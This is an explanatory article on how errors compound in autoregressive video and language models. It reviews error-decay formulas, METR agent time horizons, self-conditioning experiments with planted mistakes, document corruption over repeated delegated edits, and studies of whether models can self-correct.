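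*NVIDIA OmniDreams* presents Self Forcing as a way to eliminate compounding errors, but other accounts don't support a claim that strong. According to *On "Error Accumulation" in Causal AR World Models*, the original method trained on rollouts of about 5 seconds, and its videos usually collapse after about a dozen seconds. The errors in a 30-second video may be unlike any that built up in the first 5 seconds. The teacher model also had a context of only about 5 seconds, so it couldn't judge anything longer. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Macro-from-Micro Planning for High-Quality and Parallelized Autoregressive Long Video Generation*, estimate that errors become significant at about 30 seconds. The two estimates may differ because people set different standards for an acceptable picture.

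*Trajectory Forcing* notes that colours still shift and pictures still blur when the conditions in training completely match those in use. Unfamiliar input therefore can't be the only cause. A model trained on plenty of its own output can still add a small error to each chunk it generates.

### Anchor frames

Another approach shortens the chain of predictions. Xiang and colleagues divide a video into segments and generate it in this order:

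1. From a segment's first frame, the model generates three keyframes together: one just after the start, one in the middle and one at the end.
2. The last keyframe becomes the first frame of the next segment, and the model repeats step 1 until it has keyframes for the whole video.
3. The model fills in the frames between the keyframes, working on several segments at once.

A 30-second video at 16 frames a second has 480 frames. With 5-second segments, an error at the start would pass through six steps instead of 480. The total error falls only if each longer step adds much less than 80 times the error of a single-frame step. This is plausible because the model generates the three keyframes together, so they constrain one another.

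Joining the segments caused another error. When the model reused the compressed form of a segment's last frame directly, the picture flickered and the colours shifted, because the model encodes a video's first frame differently from the rest. Xiang and colleagues fixed this by turning that frame back into a picture and encoding it again. They demonstrated the method on 30-second videos. Viewers preferred the results to those of existing methods, and generation took about a third of the time.

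Keyframes limit drift by giving the frames between them a reference point, much as the date does in a weather model. But the video model also predicts the keyframes, so using them doesn't correct any errors they contain.

Larger models may also delay the collapse. The blog post reports, without giving measurements, that leading commercial models can already extend videos quite robustly. It also says that LingBot-World's developers trained its base model on a context of about a minute before applying methods like Self Forcing. The post's author noticed that videos of common subjects, such as a walk through a city, degraded less, which suggests that a model can better correct errors in its own frames when it was trained on many similar real ones.

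## Does a language model's chance of success fall exponentially with length?

A generated video can get slightly worse with each chunk and still be watchable, but one wrong token can make a proof or a program useless. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that this dooms autoregressive language models. His argument treats the correct answers to a question as a tree, which branches wherever more than one next token would be acceptable. If each token has a probability e of leaving the tree, and an answer that has left it never gets back, then

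P(an answer of n tokens is correct) = (1 − e)^n

The tree includes every acceptable wording, so the argument applies to essays as well as sums. The chance of success halves about every 0.693/e tokens, or 69 tokens for e = 0.01 and 693 for e = 0.001. In posts reproduced on a Japanese page of notes, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun accepts that training can make e smaller but says it can't eliminate the problem. He concludes that language models would have to stop being autoregressive.

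### Small gains in accuracy and large gains in length

The same formula gives the longest task a model can complete at a chosen success rate. Write p for the accuracy of each step, which is 1 − e, and s for the success rate. Setting pⁿ = s and taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 2.1 |
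| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small improvement on a test of single steps, but it lets a model complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that short tests can give a false impression of slowing progress. If the task length a model completes half the time doubles from 1 step to 2, 4, 8 and 16, accuracy per step rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%, so each gain is smaller than the last.

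The formula therefore puts no fixed limit on the length of a useful answer. But for any given e above zero, the chance of success approaches zero as answers get longer.

### Errors at a few key tokens

The formula assumes that e is the same for every token, that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one, as Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

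A constant e is doubtful too. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy fell during their running-sum task, partly through self-conditioning (a model's tendency to make more errors after seeing its own earlier ones). That would make success fall faster than the formula predicts. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that it usually falls more slowly, because most errors that matter occur at a few key tokens. These include factual claims and logical connectives, which depend on distant parts of the text or on general knowledge. Grammar and nearby words largely determine the other tokens, whose error rate supposedly approaches zero as the text gets longer. With k key tokens, the formula becomes

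P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

Suppose that a 100-token answer has 10 key tokens, each with a 2% chance of error, and that the other tokens are always right. The answer is correct 82% of the time. For an answer of 10,000 tokens, the result depends on how k grows:

| Growth of k | Key tokens in 10,000 | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 1,000 | 2 in a billion |
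| As the square root of length | 100 | 13% |
| As the logarithm of length | 20 | 67% |
| No growth | 10 | 82% |

Arbuzov and colleagues cite a finding that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If that share is the same at every length, k grows in proportion to length and the decay is still exponential, only slower. They hypothesize that k grows more slowly than length. Their evidence is indirect, such as a method that compresses a model's context by 99% with less than a 1.5% loss of accuracy, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured k and both error rates together on one benchmark. The other tokens also need to be almost always correct. If each had a 0.01% chance of error, the 82% in the last row would fall to 30%.

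How k grows with length probably depends on the task. In the running sum, every turn requires a correct addition, so k grows in proportion to length. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's star-shaped graph, the choice of arm is the only key token. A model that guesses among five arms succeeds 20% of the time, whether the arms have 5 nodes or 50.

Bachmann and Nagarajan use this task to distinguish errors made during generation from failures learned in training. LeCun assumes that the model has learned to predict each next token accurately and then makes occasional errors. Software that checks each step might repair those errors, but it can't recover a plan that the model never learned. In some settings, Bachmann and Nagarajan avoided the failure by training the model to predict several future tokens at once, without showing it the correct ones in between.

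The formula also underestimates the chance of success when errors cluster. With independent errors at a rate of 1% per token, only 37% of 100-token answers contain no error. Suppose instead that a model gets 20% of tokens wrong on the 5% of questions it doesn't understand, and none wrong on the rest. Its average error rate is still 1%, but 95% of its answers contain no error.

### Errors that a model can recover from

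A model that notices a mistake can sometimes repair it. Suppose that a model on track goes off track with probability 0.01 at each step, and that a model off track gets back with probability 0.2. If q(t) is the chance of being off track at step t, then

q(t+1) = 0.8·q(t) + 0.01·(1 − q(t)) = 0.79·q(t) + 0.01

This is the error recurrence with a = 0.79, so q levels off at 0.01/0.21, or 4.8%. In the long run, about 95% of steps are on track. But the chance of completing 500 steps without any error is 0.99^500, or 0.7%.

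A programmer who wants working code cares about the 95%, since a bug the model has already fixed does no harm. The 0.7% matters if every step must be right, as in the running sum. In many tasks, some errors can be fixed and others, such as deleting the only copy of a file, are permanent. If 1 in 50 errors is permanent, the chance of success again falls exponentially, but it takes about 3,600 steps to halve instead of 69. The e in LeCun's formula is the rate of permanent errors, which can be much lower than the rate of visible mistakes.

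In a May 2026 post, Miranda proposes testing whether LeCun's formula or a two-state model better fits a language model's success rates at different lengths. The language model would work with a verifier, such as the type-checker of the proof language Lean, and could try again when the verifier rejected an invalid step. The post reports no result.

### A half-life for AI agents

The best-known data on length and success come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, mostly by timing people on it, and has agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the agent's success rates:

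P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as t grows. The 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which the chance of success is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that h measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent can work by itself.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. If an agent has the same risk of failing in every minute of human work, its success rate falls exponentially and h is its half-life:

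P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

If the chance of success falls exponentially with length, doubling a task's length squares that chance. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

A constant risk of failure also implies that a model's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first study, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted ratio, given the noise in the data.

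Claude Opus 4.5 fits the constant-risk model much less well. On METR's original set of tasks, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, so constant risk predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. METR's figure was 27 minutes, or 0.09 times the 50% horizon.

Newer data give a similar ratio. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on a larger set of tasks. Its 80% horizon works out at about 1 hour 10 minutes, or 0.10 of the 50% horizon.

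METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the March 2023 version of GPT-4 a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes on the same larger set. If these horizons were half-lives, the failure rate per minute of human work would have fallen about 200-fold between that model and Opus 4.6. LeCun's formula allows for such progress because training can reduce e.

### Why the 80% horizon is so short

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a low ratio even if the risk within each task is constant. Suppose that, at every length, 60% of tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 18 hours, and 40% are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The overall success rate falls to 80% at 28 minutes, because the agent is already failing many of the hard tasks. It doesn't reach 50% until about 4 hours 45 minutes, because the agent still completes most of the easy ones. The ratio is about 0.10. (The numbers in this example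 were chosen to resemble Opus 4.5's, so they show only that such a mixture is possible.)

Tasks of similar length vary greatly in difficulty for AI agents. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, it would solve only 1 in 64 tasks in six out of six attempts. A statistical reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimates that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long.

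Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the risk of failure to change with length:

P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

With κ = 1, this is Ord's constant risk. If κ is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for people. For a 50% horizon of 5 hours, the curve gives:

| κ | 80% horizon | Success on a 20-hour task |
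|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant risk) | 97 minutes | 6% |
| 0.6 | 45 minutes | 20% |
| 0.37 | 14 minutes | 31% |

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord accepted that agents probably don't have a constant risk. He put κ at about 0.6 for most models and noted that it had changed little as models improved, because the improvement came from a lower risk at every length. Opus 4.5 still puzzled him. Its estimated κ was similar to other models', but its ratio was 0.09, and a κ of 0.6 gives 0.15. He thought noise in the data might be responsible.

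Hamilton suggests that people's lower κ reflects better error correction. But METR's data cover separate tasks of different lengths and don't show when an agent fails within a task. In the example of easy and hard tasks, hard tasks make up 40% of all tasks but only about 4% of those on which the agent is still succeeding after two hours of human work. The overall risk of failure has therefore fallen, although the agent hasn't become better at correcting errors. Ord noted in 2025 that the human results may have a similar problem because they combine people of different abilities.

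The ratio is low partly because of how METR fits its curve. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve flatter, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When METR counted Opus 4.6 as succeeding on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. That raises the ratio above 0.2, much closer to what constant risk would produce.

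Errors in the human times have a similar effect, since a task listed as one hour that takes three looks unusually hard. METR has timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of 8 hours or more and relies on estimates for the rest. A rough correction for this noise changes Opus 4.6's horizons to 7 hours 38 minutes and 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of 0.17, but METR considers the correction very uncertain.

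The data are least informative about very long tasks and very high success rates. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. For high success rates, Ord reports that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's curve does, although the two fit the data about equally well. An agent that succeeds on half of all tasks that take a person five hours could therefore have a 99% horizon of several minutes or only a few seconds.

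## Do a language model's mistakes carry forward and cause more mistakes?

Success rates on whole tasks, such as METR's, don't show how an early mistake affects later steps. The mistake can stay in the work, making later results wrong even if the model does everything else correctly. It can also make the model more likely to make new mistakes. In the error recurrence, the first effect is the inherited error a·e(t), and the second is an increase in ε.

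An experiment in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows, almost in isolation, how a mistake carries forward. Qwen3-8B, a small language model, received 400 records one at a time and had to number its answers. It never miscounted in 20 runs, or 8,000 steps. Serval then repeated the runs, but added 10 to the number in one of the model's answers at about step 100. In all 20 runs, the model counted on from the false number and was still 10 too high about 20 steps later. Each number was one more than the last, so the model made no new mistake. When the test software stated the correct count before every later record, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in every run.

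A single reminder was less reliable. In a harder version, irrelevant text before each record made the model miscount, and the software gave the correct count once, just after the first error. In 5 of 15 runs, the model still continued from its own wrong number and never returned to the true count.

### Planting errors in a running sum

Sinha and colleagues used their running-sum task to look for the second effect. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and told them to give each new total without writing out any steps. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that drop would have taken about 69 turns.

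Step accuracy also fell as the runs went on. An error carried forward doesn't lower step accuracy, so the models must have been making new errors more often.

Accuracy could have fallen because the context was getting longer or because it contained more of the model's own mistakes. The two increase together in an ordinary run, so Sinha and colleagues separated them by replacing the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format and controlling what share were wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, any decline since the first turn had to come from the length of the context. If accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, the errors had to be the cause, because the length was the same. They found both effects, the second of which is called self-conditioning.

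Larger models handled long tasks better. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But their accuracy still fell as the share of planted errors rose.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets a model learn a task from examples in its prompt. The model has learned to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a list of sums with many mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes. Larger models are better at picking up such patterns, which would explain why size doesn't help. Self-conditioning would then have a different cause from exposure bias, where the model does badly because its input is unfamiliar.

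Self-conditioning doesn't have to make a run collapse. Suppose that the chance of a new error is b after a perfect history and rises by c times the share of earlier turns that were wrong. If c is below 1, the share of wrong turns, s, eventually settles where

s = b + c·s, or s = b/(1 − c)

With b = 1%, the share of wrong answers settles at 2% for c = 0.5 and at 10% for c = 0.9. If c is 1 or more, the share keeps rising until nearly every turn is wrong. The limit has the same form as ε/(1 − a) in the error recurrence. Researchers can estimate c by planting errors, which changes only the share of wrong answers, and measuring how much the error rate changes.

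Another remedy is to delete old turns. Gemma3-12B kept the running sum correct for longer when its context included only the most recent turns, and it did better with fewer of them. Part of the improvement may have come from the shorter context rather than the removal of old errors. Deleting turns can reduce new errors, but if the last total is wrong, the model still adds to it. The remedy also works only in tasks like this one, where the latest answer contains everything needed to continue.

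### Models that reason before they answer

Thinking models write out their reasoning before each answer, and developers train them to do so with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. The Qwen3 thinking models didn't self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same whether the planted history was all correct or all wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The training may have made the models less inclined to continue whatever pattern they see. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models didn't refer to their earlier answers when reasoning about the current turn. Ordinary models asked to reason step by step still became less accurate as the share of planted errors rose.

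Reasoning also let models do far more steps in one turn. For this test, Sinha and colleagues gave each model a list of words and searched for the longest list whose numbers it could add correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't get beyond about six. These were the results for some leading thinking models in 2025:

| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied error rate per step |
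|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The last column applies the horizon formula, which assumes independent errors and no recovery. But a sum isn't a strict chain of steps. A model can add the numbers in any order or in groups, and an error in one group doesn't affect the work on the others.

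*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) uses a stricter chain, in which a model carries out MD5, a procedure that turns a file into a short fingerprint, through 196 tool calls that depend on one another. A single wrong bit almost certainly spoils the fingerprint. To finish such a chain correctly half the time, a model needs 99.65% accuracy per step. The paper presents its result as evidence against pessimism about compounding errors. It made the arithmetic reliable by having the model work out each basic operation several times and keeping the most common answer. Such voting gave only small gains in the running sum, perhaps because it removes errors that vary between attempts but not those that most attempts share.

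### Wrong answers earlier in a conversation

In everyday use, a model's earlier mistakes are often wrong answers to the question it is still trying to solve. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted such answers in the model's earlier turns, then asked the question again without saying that anything was wrong. On 43 problems about shapes, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by an average of 37%. It fell by 39% when the user suggested the wrong answer instead. In a separate test on programming problems, five earlier turns with faulty code lowered accuracy by 36%.

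Models lost more accuracy when planted mistakes were repeated more often. Three small models lost between 10% and 42% of their accuracy after one planted mistake, and between 24% and 62% after five. The initial difficulty of a question explained little of the loss, since models also failed questions they had reliably answered correctly without the planted mistakes.

Much of this harm comes from copying. Nam and colleagues counted how many of each model's wrong answers to difficult four-choice science questions matched the planted one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share was 67% after two repetitions, 83% after five and 90% after ten. A model choosing at random among the three wrong options would match the planted one a third of the time. So the model is carrying the planted mistake forward, much like Serval's false count. But in the running sum, each turn brings a new word, so copying an old answer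 can't explain why new additions go wrong.

Thinking didn't fully protect models in these tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro still did worse on the shape problems even though it could use up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. One possible reason is that an earlier answer to the same question looks relevant, whereas a model doing the running sum has little need to refer to its old totals. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also found that failed attempts in the context lowered scores by 10–20% across 11 models.

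Nam and colleagues then trained three small models on conversations with planted errors, rewarding them for correct answers. The method resembles training a video model on noisy frames. When the conversation contained earlier wrong answers, these models scored on average 43% higher than models trained the same way without the errors. The training mostly restored the accuracy lost to the planted errors, and didn't always help a model improve on its own failed attempts.

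Self-conditioning may also occur within one long answer. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) varied the correctness and length of the earlier part of an answer separately, and found that errors and greater length each lowered the accuracy of the rest. Errors spread over the whole earlier part had about twice the effect of errors in the last ten items, so the most recent errors did not account for the whole effect.

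A rising error rate isn't proof of self-conditioning, though. In Serval's task, the model also had to spot records it had seen before, and it made more mistakes of this kind after step 200. Their rate rose even in runs with no earlier error of any kind, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. Five errors are weak evidence, but the rise has a simple explanation. Records the model had seen 150 or 300 steps earlier are the hardest to recognise, and they could come up only late in a run.

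These causes are harder to separate in agents doing realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs that other researchers had annotated and looked for agents that repeated their earlier mistakes. They estimate that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (general research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation). They acknowledge that judging the steps is subjective. An agent may also repeat a mistake because it can't do the task, in which case the earlier mistake isn't the cause.

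### Errors carried in a document

An error can outlast the conversation where the model made it. If a model wrongly changes a figure in a company's accounts, the next session starts from the wrong figure. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 language models for this kind of error with a benchmark called DELEGATE-52. The benchmark covers 52 fields of work, including accounting, crystallography and music notation, and has six sets of real documents for most fields.

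Each test consists of an edit and its reverse. For example:

1. The model splits a charity's accounts into separate files, one for each type of expense.
2. In a new session, it merges the files back into one, in date order.
3. A program compares the result with the original.
4. The model starts the next pair of edits from its own result, and so on for ten pairs, or 20 interactions.

A perfect model would return the original every time, so nobody has to write out the correct result of each edit. The comparison depends on the field. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g does.

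Every edit takes place in a fresh session without the earlier conversation, so earlier damage can affect the model only through the documents. That damage can still cause new mistakes, for instance if an edit refers to an entry that an earlier edit deleted. Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify a sample of the edits. Of the sampled edits from round trips that scored below 20%, it classified about 8% as impossible because of earlier damage.

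After 20 interactions, the three strongest models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost about 25% of the content on average, compared with about 50% across all 19 models. Weaker models mostly deleted content, whereas the strongest ones mostly altered it, which a user is less likely to notice.

Python code was the exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly. The models also preserved documents with a repetitive structure and many numbers better than ordinary prose. Laban and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that models do best in fields where a program can check the results, which lets developers reward correct answers in training.

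### Why two interactions don't predict twenty

If each round trip preserved the same share of what was left, the score would decay geometrically. A model that keeps 96.8% after one round trip would keep 0.968¹⁰, or 72%, after ten. The table compares this prediction with the measured scores.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 (predicted) | After 10 (measured) | After 20 (predicted) | After 20 (measured) |
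|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 85 | 86.6 | 72 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 74 | 79.5 | 55 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 75 | 79.4 | 56 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 63 | 73.3 | 39 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 64 | 62.1 | 41 | 48.3 |

All five models did better after 20 interactions than predicted. This may be partly because the edits repeat. Most sets of documents have fewer than ten pairs of edits, so the test has to reuse some, and once an edit has removed every footnote, repeating it can't remove any more. In a smaller experiment, GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 after doing the same pair of edits ten times, compared with 66.9 when the edits varied.

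Repetition can't be the whole explanation. Every set has at least five pairs of edits, so nothing repeats in the first ten interactions. By then, four of the five models were ahead of the prediction.

Differences between documents could account for this. Suppose that a quarter of documents lose 12.8% of their remaining content in each round trip and the others lose nothing. The average score is then 96.8 after one round trip, 87.6 after five and 81.4 after ten, which is close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's results. The average falls more slowly over time because the documents that lose content have less left to lose. A mixture of easy and hard tasks has a similar effect on METR's success rates. The numbers in this example were chosen to fit Gemini's results, but documents do differ greatly. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored at least 98% after 20 interactions in 11 of the 52 fields.

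The damage also occurs suddenly, which the average doesn't show. For every model, more than 80% of the total loss came from single round trips in which a document lost at least 10 points. Between these failures, some round trips were nearly perfect. About 55% of GPT-5.4's runs had at least one such failure within 20 interactions. Checking the first few edits and finding nothing wrong therefore gives little assurance about the next one.

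These large failures also help explain why GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 started level and ended 16 points apart. In the first round trip, 15% of GPT-5's runs and 18.5% of Kimi's had a large failure. Among runs that had not yet had one, GPT-5's risk stayed between about 14% and 18% in each of the next four round trips, while Kimi's fell to about 9% in the second round trip and averaged about 11% over the four. A test of two interactions can't reveal this difference, but it still gives a rough idea of a model's quality, since the three best models after two interactions were also the three best after 20.

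Scores kept falling in longer runs, though more slowly. GPT-5.4 scored below 60% after 100 interactions. Longer documents also made the problem worse. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 points after 20. Nine image models did much worse than the language models, although image scores measure similarity differently. The best image model scored only about 30% after 20 edits.

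### Would better tools prevent the damage?

In the main test, the model has to write out the whole edited document, so it can alter parts that nobody asked it to change. A person would normally change only the relevant lines. Laban and colleagues therefore gave four GPT models tools for reading and writing files and running code. After 20 interactions, the models scored about 6 points lower on average with the tools than without them, and GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3.

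In *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, a Hacker News discussion of the paper, the programmer Simon Willison objected that reading a file and writing it back is the same copying process with an extra step. The paper's figures partly support him. GPT-5.4 wrote out the text of files itself in 49% of its edits and used only code in 45%, while GPT-4.1 used only code in 10%. Laban and colleagues describe their tools as basic and say a better system might do better. The experiment therefore shows that access to tools isn't enough to prevent damage, but not how much damage a well-designed editing program would prevent.

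The test also leaves out the user, who might notice a mistake and ask the model to fix it. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a reply to discussion of the paper, describes the work as a controlled test of how well models preserve information. The scores are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how much damage they would do in an office. Between the tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, which are 16 months apart, the score after 20 interactions rose from 14.7 to 71.5, so models released since the study may lose much less information.

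## Can a model correct its errors without outside evidence?

A model that has damaged a document could reread its work and repair the damage before any user notices. It is more likely to succeed if it already has the information it needs.

A theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, sets a limit. Write X for the truth about something, Y for everything the model has to go on (its parameters and the text in its context), and Z for anything it computes from Y. If X can affect Z only through Y, then

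I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I is mutual information, the amount one quantity reveals about another. The formula means that processing data can't add to the information it contains about the world. Rereading an answer, reasoning for longer and drawing more random samples are all ways of processing Y.

Suppose that 70% of patients with certain symptoms have disease A and the rest have disease B. A model that knows only the symptoms can't be right more than 70% of the time, however long it reasons. A blood test could raise that limit. But if careless reasoning has lowered the model's accuracy to 60%, rechecking that reasoning could recover up to 10 percentage points even without the test.

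The inequality limits information, not computation. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, but finding them takes computation. More computation can therefore correct a slip in arithmetic, but it can't supply the result of an election held after the model's training ended.

### Stopping at the correct answer

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined earlier reports that models could improve their own answers. In some of those experiments, software compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the revision as soon as they matched. Huang and colleagues tested models with and without this check. The model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds.

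| Model and test | First answer | Revised with the signal | Revised twice without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The signal keeps the model from changing right answers, so its score can't fall, and even random guessing would raise it. The common-sense questions have five options each. If GPT-3.5 had picked at random among the options it hadn't yet tried, two retries would have raised its score from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the score in the table.

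Without the signal, the model has to decide for itself which answers to keep. Write A for its first accuracy, f for the share of wrong answers it fixes and d for the share of right answers it spoils. Its accuracy after one revision is

A·(1 − d) + (1 − A)·f

Revising its answers makes a model more accurate only if it fixes more wrong answers than it spoils right ones. If A is its initial accuracy, f the fraction of wrong answers it fixes, and d the fraction of right answers it spoils, then (1 − A)·f must be greater than A·d. A model that starts at 95% accuracy and fixes a fifth of its wrong answers must therefore spoil fewer than 1 in 95 of its right ones.

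The instructions caused some of the damage. The usual review prompt was a request to report any serious problems, which may have encouraged the model to find problems where there were none. When Huang and colleagues just asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify its answer and explain, its school maths score fell only from 91.5% to 91.0%. They also found that an earlier gain from self-correction came from giving fuller instructions in the review than in the original question. On that task, writing text containing certain words, a model with full instructions from the start scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1.

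### What newer models can fix

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, repeated this kind of test on five more recent models, without giving them any signal about the correct answer. One task was SAT, in which the model must set variables to true or false so that a long logical formula holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the formula part by part. Other tasks included BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, and multiple-choice expert-knowledge questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

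Their counts of changed answers give the share of its own wrong answers that each model fixed:

| Model | SAT | BBEH, open-ended | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 15% | 12% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 14% | 20% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 22% | 11% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 24% | 27% | 19% |
| Gemini Pro | 100% | 9% | 25% | 16% |

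(Gemini Pro is Gemini 3 Pro Preview except on HLE, where it is Gemini 2.5 Pro.)

Every model did best on SAT, where the formula contains all the information needed and checking an answer is easier than finding one. The models also changed very few right SAT answers to wrong ones. On HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose from 11% to 13.5% because it had so few right answers to lose. A higher score after revision therefore doesn't prove that a model can recognise its mistakes.

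These results fit the conclusion of *The Horizon Gap*, a survey by Chen, Wang and Qu (July 2026), that self-correction doesn't reliably improve reasoning without something external to check against. Self-correction can work very well on some tasks and badly on others.

### Do stronger models fix fewer of their errors?

As models improve, their remaining errors could be the hardest to correct. Li (2026) argues this in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, after testing three older models on 500 school maths problems. DeepSeek-Chat was the most accurate, at 94%, but corrected only 5 of its 30 errors (17%). GPT-3.5 corrected 45 of its 168 errors (27%), and Claude 3 Haiku corrected 43 of 148 (29%). Li's explanation is that weaker models make more arithmetic slips, while stronger ones more often misunderstand the problem.

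The evidence for this is weak. If DeepSeek's true correction rate were 28%, like that of the other two models, it would still correct five or fewer of 30 errors about 12% of the time. The models also classified their own errors, so the difference in error types depends on the same judgement that is being tested. In Stav and colleagues' results, Gemini Pro fixed the smallest share of errors on open-ended BBEH questions, but nearly the largest share on the multiple-choice ones, and it fixed all of its few SAT errors.

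When Li allowed up to three rounds of review, GPT-3.5 fixed 68% of its errors and Claude 61%, but DeepSeek only 20%. The test included only answers that were initially wrong, so it couldn't measure how often the models would have changed right answers to wrong ones. Excluding right answers gives a model an advantage similar to that of the correct-answer signal in the earlier studies.

### Planted errors and natural ones

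A model may fail to correct an error because it doesn't know better or because it doesn't use what it knows. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) distinguished these causes by putting the same error, such as "1 + 1 = 3", either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Across 14 models without special training in reasoning, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of this gap. The models had the information they needed, so the data processing inequality doesn't explain these failures.

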